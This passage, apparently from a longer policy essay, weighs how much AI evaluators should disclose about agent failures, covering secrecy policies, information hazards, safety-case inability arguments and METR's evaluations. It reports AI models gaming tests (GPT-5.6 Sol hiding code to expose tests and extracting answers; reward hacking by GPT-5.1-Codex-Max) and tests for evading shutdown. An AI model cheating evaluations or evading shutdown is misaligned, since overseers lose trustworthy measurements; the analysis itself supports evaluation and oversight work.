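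He also gives the more practical reason that MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, and the new policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

These reasons apply unevenly to failure analyses. An engineer can see at once what to do with a report that an agent ignores error messages, so waiting would resolve less uncertainty. Soares thought the danger from MIRI's ideas would be smaller if powerful AI was close, because other researchers would have too little time to develop them. This reasoning does not apply to a failure analysis, which developers might use within weeks. But MIRI's rule allows publication that has a specific safety benefit, and an evaluator could meet that condition by showing regulators that a company had botched a dangerous-capability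 test.

Soares expected the policy to have drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and other researchers would lose the chance to build on its results. The longer MIRI waited, the more likely someone else was to make the same discovery independently. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least give the field some data on the consequences.

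### Conjecture's rules

*Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) describes how Conjecture, a small AI safety company, tried to put secrecy into practice. The policy defines an infohazard as information that could hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. It gives five examples, all about training neural networks faster. Three are obvious: code, techniques, and theories that lead to techniques. The other two are the news that Conjecture has used a technique already in the literature, or that it is interested in one. Either could alert other developers to an idea they had overlooked.

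The policy has three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. Certain groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. A new project that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" starts as secret. Private information can be made public only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering Christiano as one of these outsiders.

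Conjecture kept the circles small because the chance that everyone keeps a secret falls with each person added, just as an agent's chance of completing a task falls with each added step. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90%, to 4%.

Failure analyses aren't among the five examples, but the rule for new projects would have made many of them secret at first. The example about known techniques fits them well. Developers can choose from dozens of published memory tools for agents. If an evaluator reports that one of these tools stopped an agent from forgetting instructions, developers learn which one to try first, even though the evaluator has invented nothing.

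Readers of Conjecture's policy thought it would be slow. One warned that waiting for trusted outsiders could make a decision take months instead of days. The same reader worried that Conjecture's chief executive would know every secret and have nobody to discuss them all with. Conjecture itself says that nearly all ideas are useful only as input to other people's thinking, so a rule that hides them by default gives up most of their value.

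### Deferring to people who disagree

Christiano answered worries about acting alone by saying that most safety researchers seem to favour sharing. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes a stricter test, under which researchers should hold back what others consider dangerous, even when they disagree. ("Exfohazardous" information is dangerous to the world if it gets out, but not particularly harmful to the person who hears it.) The post argues that the correct view of AI risk may look unconvincing to nearly everyone, so if all researchers release whatever seems harmless to them, they will sooner or later release something that is dangerous on the correct view, unless nobody tells anything to people outside their own camp.

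Under this rule, a serious minority who thought a failure analysis would speed up dangerous agents could block its publication, even if most people favoured publishing it. Taken literally, though, the rule gives a veto to anyone with an alarming theory. It also gives no guidance to people who, like Christiano, think withholding is itself dangerous.

### Leaving everyone else uninformed

Beth Barnes of METR argued against silence in *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, a February 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. She feared that companies could build extremely dangerous models internally while the public could not find out or decide whether they should go further. She also wanted to correct the belief that experts had the situation under control. Even MIRI turned towards policy work and outreach in 2024.

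This is a good answer to the argument against general measurement. Companies can test their own models whether or not METR publishes, so outsiders would lose the most if METR stopped. The answer is weaker against the argument about failure analyses, because officials can mostly manage with the headline result.

Outsiders who check that result do need more detail. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent analyst reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when he accounted for people's failed attempts. Using more skilled people to time the harder tasks could change the doubling time, but he couldn't test whether METR had done this and had to ask METR for the data.

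## The case for publishing by degrees

An evaluator can release part of a failure analysis instead of all or none of it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that the effect of a disclosure depends on what researchers share, with whom and when. For example, an evaluator could publish its scores today, give the transcripts to a regulator and release the rest in a year. This only helps if the evaluator can withhold much of what engineers could use and still release most of what sceptics need.

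### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can rent a server, install a freely available language model on it and get the model to answer a question. An AI system that could do this unaided would be some way towards copying itself beyond its developer's control. The agent rents the server and starts the download, which stops at 61%. It deletes the partial file and tries again, eleven times in all, until it reaches the step limit. The evaluator runs the task 40 times, and the agent never finishes.

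The cause is a full disk. The server reported this in the middle of a long message, but the scaffold passed only the beginning and end of long messages to the model, so the agent never saw the warning. The evaluator, who hasn't noticed this, could report the failure at any of five levels.

| Level | What the evaluator releases | What a sceptic learns | What an engineer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The agent can't install a model on a server" | The evaluator's opinion | The task is still unsolved |
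| Scores | No successes in 40 runs, and an average of 5 stages completed out of 8 | How often the evaluator tried, and how high the true success rate could be | How far the agent is from finishing |
| Category counts | 26 runs failed by looping, 8 by premature termination, 6 by weak planning | Most of the failures may be easy to fix, if the labels are right | Looping is the first thing to work on |
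| Described examples | An account of the repeated download | A reason to ask why the download stopped, but no answer | What sets off the loop, and an idea for a fix, such as checking the disk after two failures |
| Full transcripts with the scaffold | Every message from all 40 runs, and the software | The agent never saw the warning, so these runs say little about the model's limits | The exact cause, with working code and the completed stages to copy |

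An agent with a true success rate of p would fail all 40 runs with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, which drops below 5% once p is above about 7%. The sceptic can conclude from the scores that the agent probably succeeds less than about 7% of the time with this scaffold, but still wants to know how it would do with a better one.

Here the engineer has a usable idea by the fourth level, while the sceptic needs the fifth to overturn the verdict. The fact that overturns it is of little use to other engineers, whose scaffolds probably handle long messages differently. Publishing only that fact wouldn't work in practice, because an evaluator who knew about the fault would have fixed it and run the test again. Someone else has to read the full transcripts to find such mistakes, but that doesn't require releasing them to the whole public.

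Evaluators can also publish what agents can do without saying which model did it, so that no company gets a ranking to advertise. In the comments under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a reader worried that companies would compete for the best results on ARC Evals's tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task. A reply pointed out that the group had published only the number of agents that completed each task.

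In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, issued *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which proposes different versions of a report for different readers. The public would get general methods, main findings and limitations. "Trusted networks" would also get detailed methods, detailed results and an account of any scaffolding. Specific exploitable weaknesses would go only to those responsible for dealing with them, at least until the developer had fixed them or a set time, such as 12 months, had passed.

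Many of the experts consulted wanted the scaffolding details to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators might state how many hours they spent improving the agent. Sceptics could use that figure to judge the effort, and it would tell engineers almost nothing. The trusted networks are a worse fit for failure analyses because they include other AI developers. Including them makes sense when the main worry is terrorists seeking biological information, but if the worry is that developers will build more capable agents, the details would go to the people best placed to build them.

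### What a partial release gives away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a way to see what might leak at each level. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes six forms:

- **Data hazard:** specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
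- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the details.
- **Attention hazard:** the information is already known, but somebody points out how much it matters.
- **Template hazard:** readers can imitate an example, such as a rival firm's way of organising its work.
- **Signalling hazard:** a message reveals something about its sender.
- **Evocation hazard:** a vivid presentation has effects that a dry one would not.

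Full transcripts are mostly a data hazard, and the scaffold is also a template. A described example can be an idea hazard. Category counts are mainly an attention hazard, since every developer already knows that agents get stuck in loops. Bostrom argues that drawing attention to something already known can still do harm, because an adversary has countless options to search through and a hint shortens the search. Conjecture treated news about known techniques as sensitive for much the same reason.

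Redaction can give a hint too. Bostrom warns that someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If an evaluator publishes everything except its section on memory, rivals may look harder at memory.

Most of the engineers who would use a failure analysis mean no harm, so the risk is what Nick Bostrom calls a development hazard, in which progress creates dangerous abilities regardless of who makes it. His paper "Information Hazards" lists possible harms without estimating their size, and he thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing.

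### Who gains from each part

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of AI research would help attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. A large laboratory with thousands of its own failed runs may be above the zone, and a hobbyist who can't change a scaffold is below it. Small companies that build scaffolds are probably inside it.

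Different parts of a publication help different groups. Scientific insights help highly capable groups that had nearly found them on their own, while code helps less capable groups, because more capable ones could rebuild it from the description. By this reasoning, an evaluator who describes failures but withholds the scaffold mainly slows weaker developers. Withholding it achieves little if the danger comes from the leading laboratories.

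Researchers often defend publishing something by arguing that someone else would soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe set this argument aside and tell researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise each evaluator could use the others as a reason to publish, and all of them would. Christiano's point that developers often find ideas independently still counts, because that would happen even if no evaluator published.

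Publication helps defenders if an effective remedy exists and can spread easily. The paper expresses doubt that this is common in AI. For example, criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can easily stop people from trusting familiar voices. The paper "tentatively argue[s]" that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

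Their paper deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open research, so its conclusion doesn't apply directly to agent failures. For agent failures, a defender is someone who discovers that an inability argument is wrong and can act on that discovery. The remedy is to guard or restrict the model, which one company or regulator can often do centrally. Few people can apply this remedy, so few people need the transcripts, which favours a limited release over a public one.

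### Software flaws

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later. One of Shevlane and Dafoe's interviewees put the usual delay at about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe think the practice often favours defenders, because makers can fix most flaws within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. The paper gives these reasons to expect a good outcome but doesn't count the attacks prevented.

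The practice works less well when a fix is expensive. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

OpenAI borrowed the idea of staged disclosure in 2019, when it delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that holding the model back was futile. Developers with access to an agent's underlying model could similarly get around a withheld failure analysis by running their own tests and reading the transcripts. This would take time and money, so withholding the analysis would slow them down but not stop them.

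The precedent fits some agent failures well. If customers can talk an agent into revealing other people's data, the developer should hear about it first, and everyone is safer once it has fixed the problem. It also makes sense to tell a company privately that its test for dangerous capabilities was faulty, so that it can repeat the test before anyone exploits the mistake.

It works poorly for looping and weak planning. Unlike a software patch, which removes a danger, repairing these failures makes an agent more capable, and may create a danger if the agent was failing at a dangerous task. A published software flaw is of little use to attackers once the patch has spread, but a published agent failure still helps every other developer whose agent has the same weakness, even after the first developer has repaired its own. A head start for the first developer therefore does not make later publication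 safer. A long enough delay might, if newer models no longer fail in that way, but the decision that depended on the inability argument may have been made long before then.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish only part of some dangerous research concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

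The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) recounts that in December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and share them only with researchers who needed them. The board had no legal power over the journals, but the journals agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government write a plan for giving the details to all responsible scientists who asked.

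The plan never worked. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva called for full publication. In March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It had decided that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. One member, Ken Berns, gave Holtcamp another reason: "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job.

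The board faced much the same problem as an evaluator with a failed dangerous-capability test. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* lists monitoring wild birds for dangerous mutations as a possible benefit of the research. Anyone doing that would need to know which mutations to look for, but the same details could help someone make a weapon.

Limited access should be easier to arrange for agent failures than for the flu research. The flu details had to reach scientists and health officials in many countries, whereas an evaluator may need to share its analysis with only a few outside assessors and a regulator. An account of why one agent failed also becomes less useful as models change, while a recipe for a virus can stay dangerous for decades.

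The US government then started reviewing such research before it began. Epstein describes 2013 rules that let the US health department fund certain H5N1 experiments only if, among other things, it expected the scientists to share their results broadly. Before running a test, an evaluator can likewise decide who will see the transcripts. It has less reason to cancel the test than a funder has to refuse an experiment, because without the test nobody would learn whether the agent was dangerous.

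### Objections and replies

*Meta-Harness* (2026) offers some evidence that engineers need more than category counts, although critics who favor secrecy can argue that the counts are enough. The paper used a text-classification task to test an automated system that proposes improvements to a scaffold. Given only scores, the system reached a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries written by a language model raised this only to 34.9%, while full transcripts raised it to 50.0%. The best result with summaries was lower than the best with scores alone.

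The experiment suggests that an evaluator who withholds the transcripts withholds most of the useful information. But the experiment involved classifying text, which is far simpler than running an agent for hours, and its summaries weren't category counts. A human engineer might also use a count differently. After learning that looping is the main weakness, they could search their own logs for loops and find the details there.

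Sceptics have the opposite complaint, that redaction can hide weak evidence. In the server example, a company could withhold the transcripts as too dangerous and so conceal, perhaps unknowingly, that its scaffold was broken. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to distrust insiders who insist on secrecy. To address this, an outside assessor could read everything and publish its own judgement of whether the withheld material supports the company's claim. The company could also list what it removed and why.

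Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They reasoned that outsiders need to check such a claim, and that the results contain less that could cause harm if the ability is absent. The first reason applies fully to failure analyses. The second applies to a low score on a biology quiz, but a failure analysis may explain how to supply what the model lacks.

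All of this depends on the chosen readers being independent. A reader whom the company selects and pays, and who needs its permission to publish, may hesitate to call its evidence weak. Someone other than the company could choose the readers and guarantee their right to publish a conclusion without the sensitive details. In 2011, *Science* asked for broader access, for every responsible scientist who requested it. That would give critics access as well as supporters, but someone would have to decide who counted as responsible.

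## What a record of failures proves about what an agent cannot do

How much a sceptic needs to see depends on what the evaluator wants the failures to prove. They usually support an inability argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries use safety cases, and two papers from 2024 explain how an AI developer could build one on the results of dangerous-capability tests.

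### From a failed test to a claim of safety

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four ways to argue that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it wouldn't cause one even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. An argument from inability has to hold even if the developer gave the model away and removed every restriction. It has six steps:

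1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways in which people or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the strategies on the list. If the fear is that an AI could earn money and spread across the internet, the proxy might be opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs.
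3. The AI fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of people doing them.
4. The fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the AI had it.
5. The AI will go on failing for as long as it is in use, including after people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people and AI systems it is worried about.

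A failed test supports only step 3. Clymer and colleagues note that it is much harder for a developer to prove that a model lacks an ability than to prove that it has one, which a demonstration can do. For example, fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability if there are too few examples or if none of them shows the method the model would have used to succeed.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, fill in the argument for cyberattacks.

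| Link | In the cyberattack example | How it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure | Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may not know them |
| Proxy task | "Capture-the-flag" challenges, where the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text | A developer in a hurry to release may choose tasks that its model does badly |
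| Evaluation setting | An agent attempts the challenges with some human oversight | Attackers may work with the model in some other way |
| Result | The agent scores below a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled kind of attacker | The evaluators may not have brought out everything the model can do |
| Conclusion | The model doesn't raise non-experts to the level of an apprentice | Somebody may build a better agent from the same model |

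Goemans and colleagues argue that developers only have to run this for the easiest dangerous attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The weak point that concerns failure analysis is the result, because a low score can have very different causes. Suppose the agent solves 3 of 60 challenges. It could know nothing about hacking, or it could be breaking into most of the systems and then submitting the hidden string in the wrong format. In the second case, changing one line of code would give it a dangerous score. The evaluator can't distinguish these cases by the failure rate, and so has to read the failed runs and explain them. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep improving the agent until further effort brings little and no spurious failures remain, meaning failures with an easy fix, such as a bug or a bad habit. They also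 want independent reviewers to read the transcripts.

Goemans and colleagues also recommend that evaluators watch public leaderboards and developer forums for new agent designs, so that their own agent stays close to the best available. They list as a weakness of the whole argument that some developers have reasons to hide their improvements. If a company stops its agents from looping and tells nobody, other people's inability arguments may go out of date without their knowing.

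### METR's three kinds of failure

Goemans and colleagues took the rule about spurious failures from METR's 2024 guidelines. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. So it asked evaluators to sort the remaining failures by how easy they would be to fix.

| Kind | What it means | METR's examples | What to do on the final test |
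|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | Refusing on ethical grounds; submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left; a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | Misunderstanding a tricky technical idea; forgetting the goal; struggling to use information from earlier in the run | Let it stand, after trying to fix it on practice tasks |
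| Trade-off | Easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out; persisting too long with an unpromising approach | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks and let what remains stand |

(The budget is the amount of text the agent may read and write before the scaffold stops it.)

The evaluator starts with practice tasks, which METR calls the dev set. It fixes every spurious failure there. It also works on the other kinds of failure until it has dealt with all the major ones, or with the five most important if new ones keep appearing. It runs the agent on the test tasks only after this work is done.

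METR gives three signs that a bad habit is spurious: an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it, a model like GPT-4 could learn to spot it, and the mistakes mostly go in the same direction. For example, one line of instructions might cure an agent of always assuming that a task must be easier than it is, but no single instruction will help an agent whose judgement is so poor that it sometimes guesses too easy and sometimes too hard.

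Under these rules the label on a failure helps to determine the score, so a company could cheat by calling its agent's failures real. METR has two defences against this. Outsiders can read the test transcripts and check that every failed run has an explanation and that the rules allow it to count. When evaluators use their discretion to exclude or repeat runs, the total must not go down, and METR treats a lower total as evidence of gaming.

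METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct and respond to fixing as expected. METR's *Resources* adds that mislabeling failures can make an evaluator's estimate too high or too low. Some fixable weaknesses also never appear as a particular failure. For example, a clumsy prompt might make an agent slightly worse at everything, and a reviewer would find nothing in the transcripts to fix.

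### Common failures that prove little

METR classifies several of the failures that researchers report most as spurious, which makes them weak support for a safety case. These include stopping early with budget to spare, "repetitive behaviors" and fixation on one unhelpful action. The last two cover much of what people call looping. Weak planning and poor error recovery may or may not be spurious, depending on the details. The strongest evidence comes from failures with no obvious repair, such as losing sight of the goal or reasoning wrongly about a hard technical point.

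A company reporting that "most runs ended in a loop" may therefore have shown very little about its model's limits, although the report sounds damning. Published taxonomies don't help much, because researchers designed their categories for other purposes. Wang and colleagues label about half of the failures they studied as planning errors, a category that includes stopping too early, so a reader can't tell how many of them METR would accept as evidence of a model's limits. The same question applies to each of the individual failures that Anthropic's system cards present as such evidence.

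The boundary between the kinds of failure isn't always where common sense would put it. In the earlier example of an agent that tried to install a model on a server, the scaffold dropped the middle of long messages, so the agent never saw that the disk was full. METR lists truncation that makes important information less obvious as a trade-off, since a scaffold that shows everything will run out of room. An evaluator could follow the guidelines and still count those failures, provided it had tried to fix the problem on practice tasks and the fix hadn't carried over.

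An invented case shows how much the labels given to failures can matter. A company wants to show that its agent can't take over a practice server, and it has agreed with a regulator that a success rate below 20% counts as safe. In 50 runs the agent succeeds 4 times. Of the 46 failures, 12 are early stops, 18 are loops and 16 are technical reasoning errors. The company reruns the 12 early stops with a reminder to check the work, and 5 succeed. It reruns the 18 loops with a scaffold that interrupts repeated commands, and 6 succeed.

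| How the company treats the failures | Successes out of 50 | Rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stand | 4 | 8% | Safe |
| Early stops rerun, loops stand | 9 | 18% | Safe |
| Early stops and loops rerun | 15 | 30% | Not safe |
| Early stops and loops counted as successes | 34 | 68% | Not safe |

The conclusion depends on what kind of loops these were. If the agent kept repeating the same command out of habit, METR would call that spurious. If it kept trying small variations on an attack that wasn't working, that is closer to a trade-off, because an agent that gives up sooner would do worse on tasks that reward persistence. Two honest reviewers might disagree about some of the 18 runs, and the word "loop" in a table is too little detail to settle the disagreement.

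The bottom row is too harsh as an estimate, since most of the reruns failed again, but it is useful as an easy test. If an agent stays under the limit even when every doubtful failure counts as a success, nobody has to argue about the labels. This company's agent doesn't stay under the limit on that count, and its sample is also too small, because 9 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%.

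### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR applied much of this to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It asked whether that model, or anything OpenAI might build in the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster or survive on its own by acquiring money and computers and evading shutdown.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for one model (95% confidence interval: 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), then read many of the failed runs of an earlier version. Some of the failures were genuine, but others happened because the tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent didn't have. When METR removed seven such tasks, the horizon rose 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the flawed tasks hadn't concealed an unusually large difference between the two models.

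METR called this procedure highly biased because it looked only at failures. A reviewer who reads only failed runs will find the tasks that are unfairly hard and miss the ones that are unfairly easy.

Successes needed checking too. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacking, in which an agent gets its score by exploiting the test, and people confirmed 14. Marking those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Counting the hacks as successes and removing the seven tasks gave a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes.

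The choice of scaffold also affected the result. In a rough comparison, the model's time horizon was under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which METR suspected was built for a different way of working. An evaluator who used only that scaffold would have reported many more failures and learned less about the model.

METR's conclusion about safety depended mostly on a projection. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons for the model and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It extrapolated each pair forward, starting 60 days before the release in case OpenAI had already been using an equally good model internally. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of calculating it would give less than 20 hours.

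METR judged that even 20 hours would be too little for either danger. It reasoned that agents do worse in real life than on tidy test tasks, citing agents that could pass hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. For part of step 4 in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, METR relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

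This is a better use of failures than simply claiming that the agent can't do something. Twenty hours is about seven times 2 hours 42 minutes, whereas the review of failed runs changed the result by a factor of 1.3. Even if every disputed decision went against METR, the central estimate would be 5 hours 15 minutes, and 20 hours is almost four times that. But the top of that estimate's range is 17.4 hours, which is close to 20.

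### What METR measured later

The projection held up fairly well for OpenAI. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. That was twice its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was therefore about 6 hours, less than half of the worst case. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, reached only 11.3 hours by METR's usual scoring.

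Other companies' models got further than the projected 13 hours 25 minutes. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it may already have passed that figure in February. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May. METR put that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. This doesn't refute the projection, because METR had based its growth rates on OpenAI's models alone. But an official who had used the projection as a worst case for the whole industry would have been wrong within weeks of the date.

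The comparison isn't exact, because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the November report, but Lee gives it as about 3 hours. Some of the apparent growth therefore probably comes from the change in tasks.

It is harder to say whether the conclusion about danger held. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports METR's premise that tests overstate what agents can do, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google which show that agents there manage much shorter tasks on real research than the benchmarks imply. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. Staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure is above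 METR's tenfold threshold, but it comes from informal polls and interviews at a different company, after the six months had ended.

Anthropic's own claim of inability may have become false even sooner. The company had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best estimate for October was a doubling of the pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Step 5 of the argument, that the system will go on failing while it is in use, is hard to support when the developer replaces the system every few months.

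### Eleven hours or 270

How METR scored some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs mattered more than anything else METR measured. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's interim submissions included code it had hidden there that exposed the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same type of scaffold.

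| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The results are so far apart because of how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, which can be written as

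p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (50% success at 2 hours 40 minutes and 80% at about 30 minutes) imply a β of about 0.83. With that β, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours would pass 43% of 16-hour tasks, and an agent with a horizon of 270 hours would pass 91%. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The first agent would pass about two of those five, and the second would pass four or five.

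The lengths of these tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) said in its January update that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

None of the three ways to treat a cheating run is enough to show that the model lacks an ability. Such a run shows that the model didn't solve the task properly that time, but not whether it could have. Counting the run as a failure may hide an ability, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The 2024 guidelines suggest a fourth option, closing the loophole and running the task again, though that takes time and the model may find another loophole.

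The usual rule of scoring cheats as failures is also in some tension with METR's earlier advice. In 2024 METR worried that evaluators would make a model look weaker by declaring its successes spurious, and it recommended altering and rerunning such tasks only when there was a clear bug or when people, too, now found the task easier. The usual rule also makes a model look weaker. That is reasonable for a chart of progress, but a safety case should not understate what a model can do, particularly when the model cheats by breaking into hidden files, a skill that a cyber evaluation is meant to detect.

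METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and relied little on the record of failures.

### Can failures ever set an upper limit?

Some critics think that even a careful analysis of failures cannot prove what an agent is unable to do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), writing at MIRI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish lower bounds on ability and never upper bounds. After an agent fails a task, somebody might still get the same model to complete it by training it further, giving it better tools or finding a new way to use it. Evaluators have no principled way to know when they have found everything a model can do.

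The main example is the jump from 5% to 100% on Meta's hacking test. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and reached 100% after several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception, in principle, for misuse, where evaluators only need to be better than attackers at getting the model to do harm. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version without safety training. But they would lose much of their lead if somebody stole the model, and they can't easily judge how well a foreign government would do. An AI acting on its own is harder to evaluate, because it might use its abilities better than any evaluator could. Fine-tuning can't bring out a skill that no person has, since nobody can supply the examples.

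METR had partly conceded this point in its guidelines, which acknowledge that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. Evaluators don't have to rule this out. They only have to declare that they know of no approach that would predictably produce such a gain. This is a much weaker claim than saying the agent can't do the task, but other people can test it by trying to beat the score or by comparing a projection with what later models do. The Naptime result is the strongest evidence against stopping at the first score. METR's rules call for using the best available tools and explaining every failed test run. Following them might have shown that the 5% was too low, although nobody can say how much of the gap this would have closed.

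The other reply is that the agent's abilities are far below the dangerous level. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, a model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they find it hard to rule out that later changes, such as better scaffolds, will make an AI system dangerous, so they ask developers for a large margin of safety. An evaluator can show such a margin by finding that the agent also fails easier versions of the dangerous task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* likewise considers the argument good for systems with low enough abilities, and says that confidence should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

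This seems a sufficient answer for weak models. Barnett and Thiergart are right that failures can't prove a limit, but a regulator doesn't need proof to conclude that a model which can't open a file won't run a cyberattack. The answer gets weaker as models improve, and its supporters accept this. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as strong but say it scales poorly, because a system that could do half of the world's mental work would probably already have some of the dangerous abilities. A margin today also doesn't guarantee that evaluators will get a warning later, since Barnett and Thiergart point out that a dangerous ability could arrive at the same time as the lesser ability being watched for.

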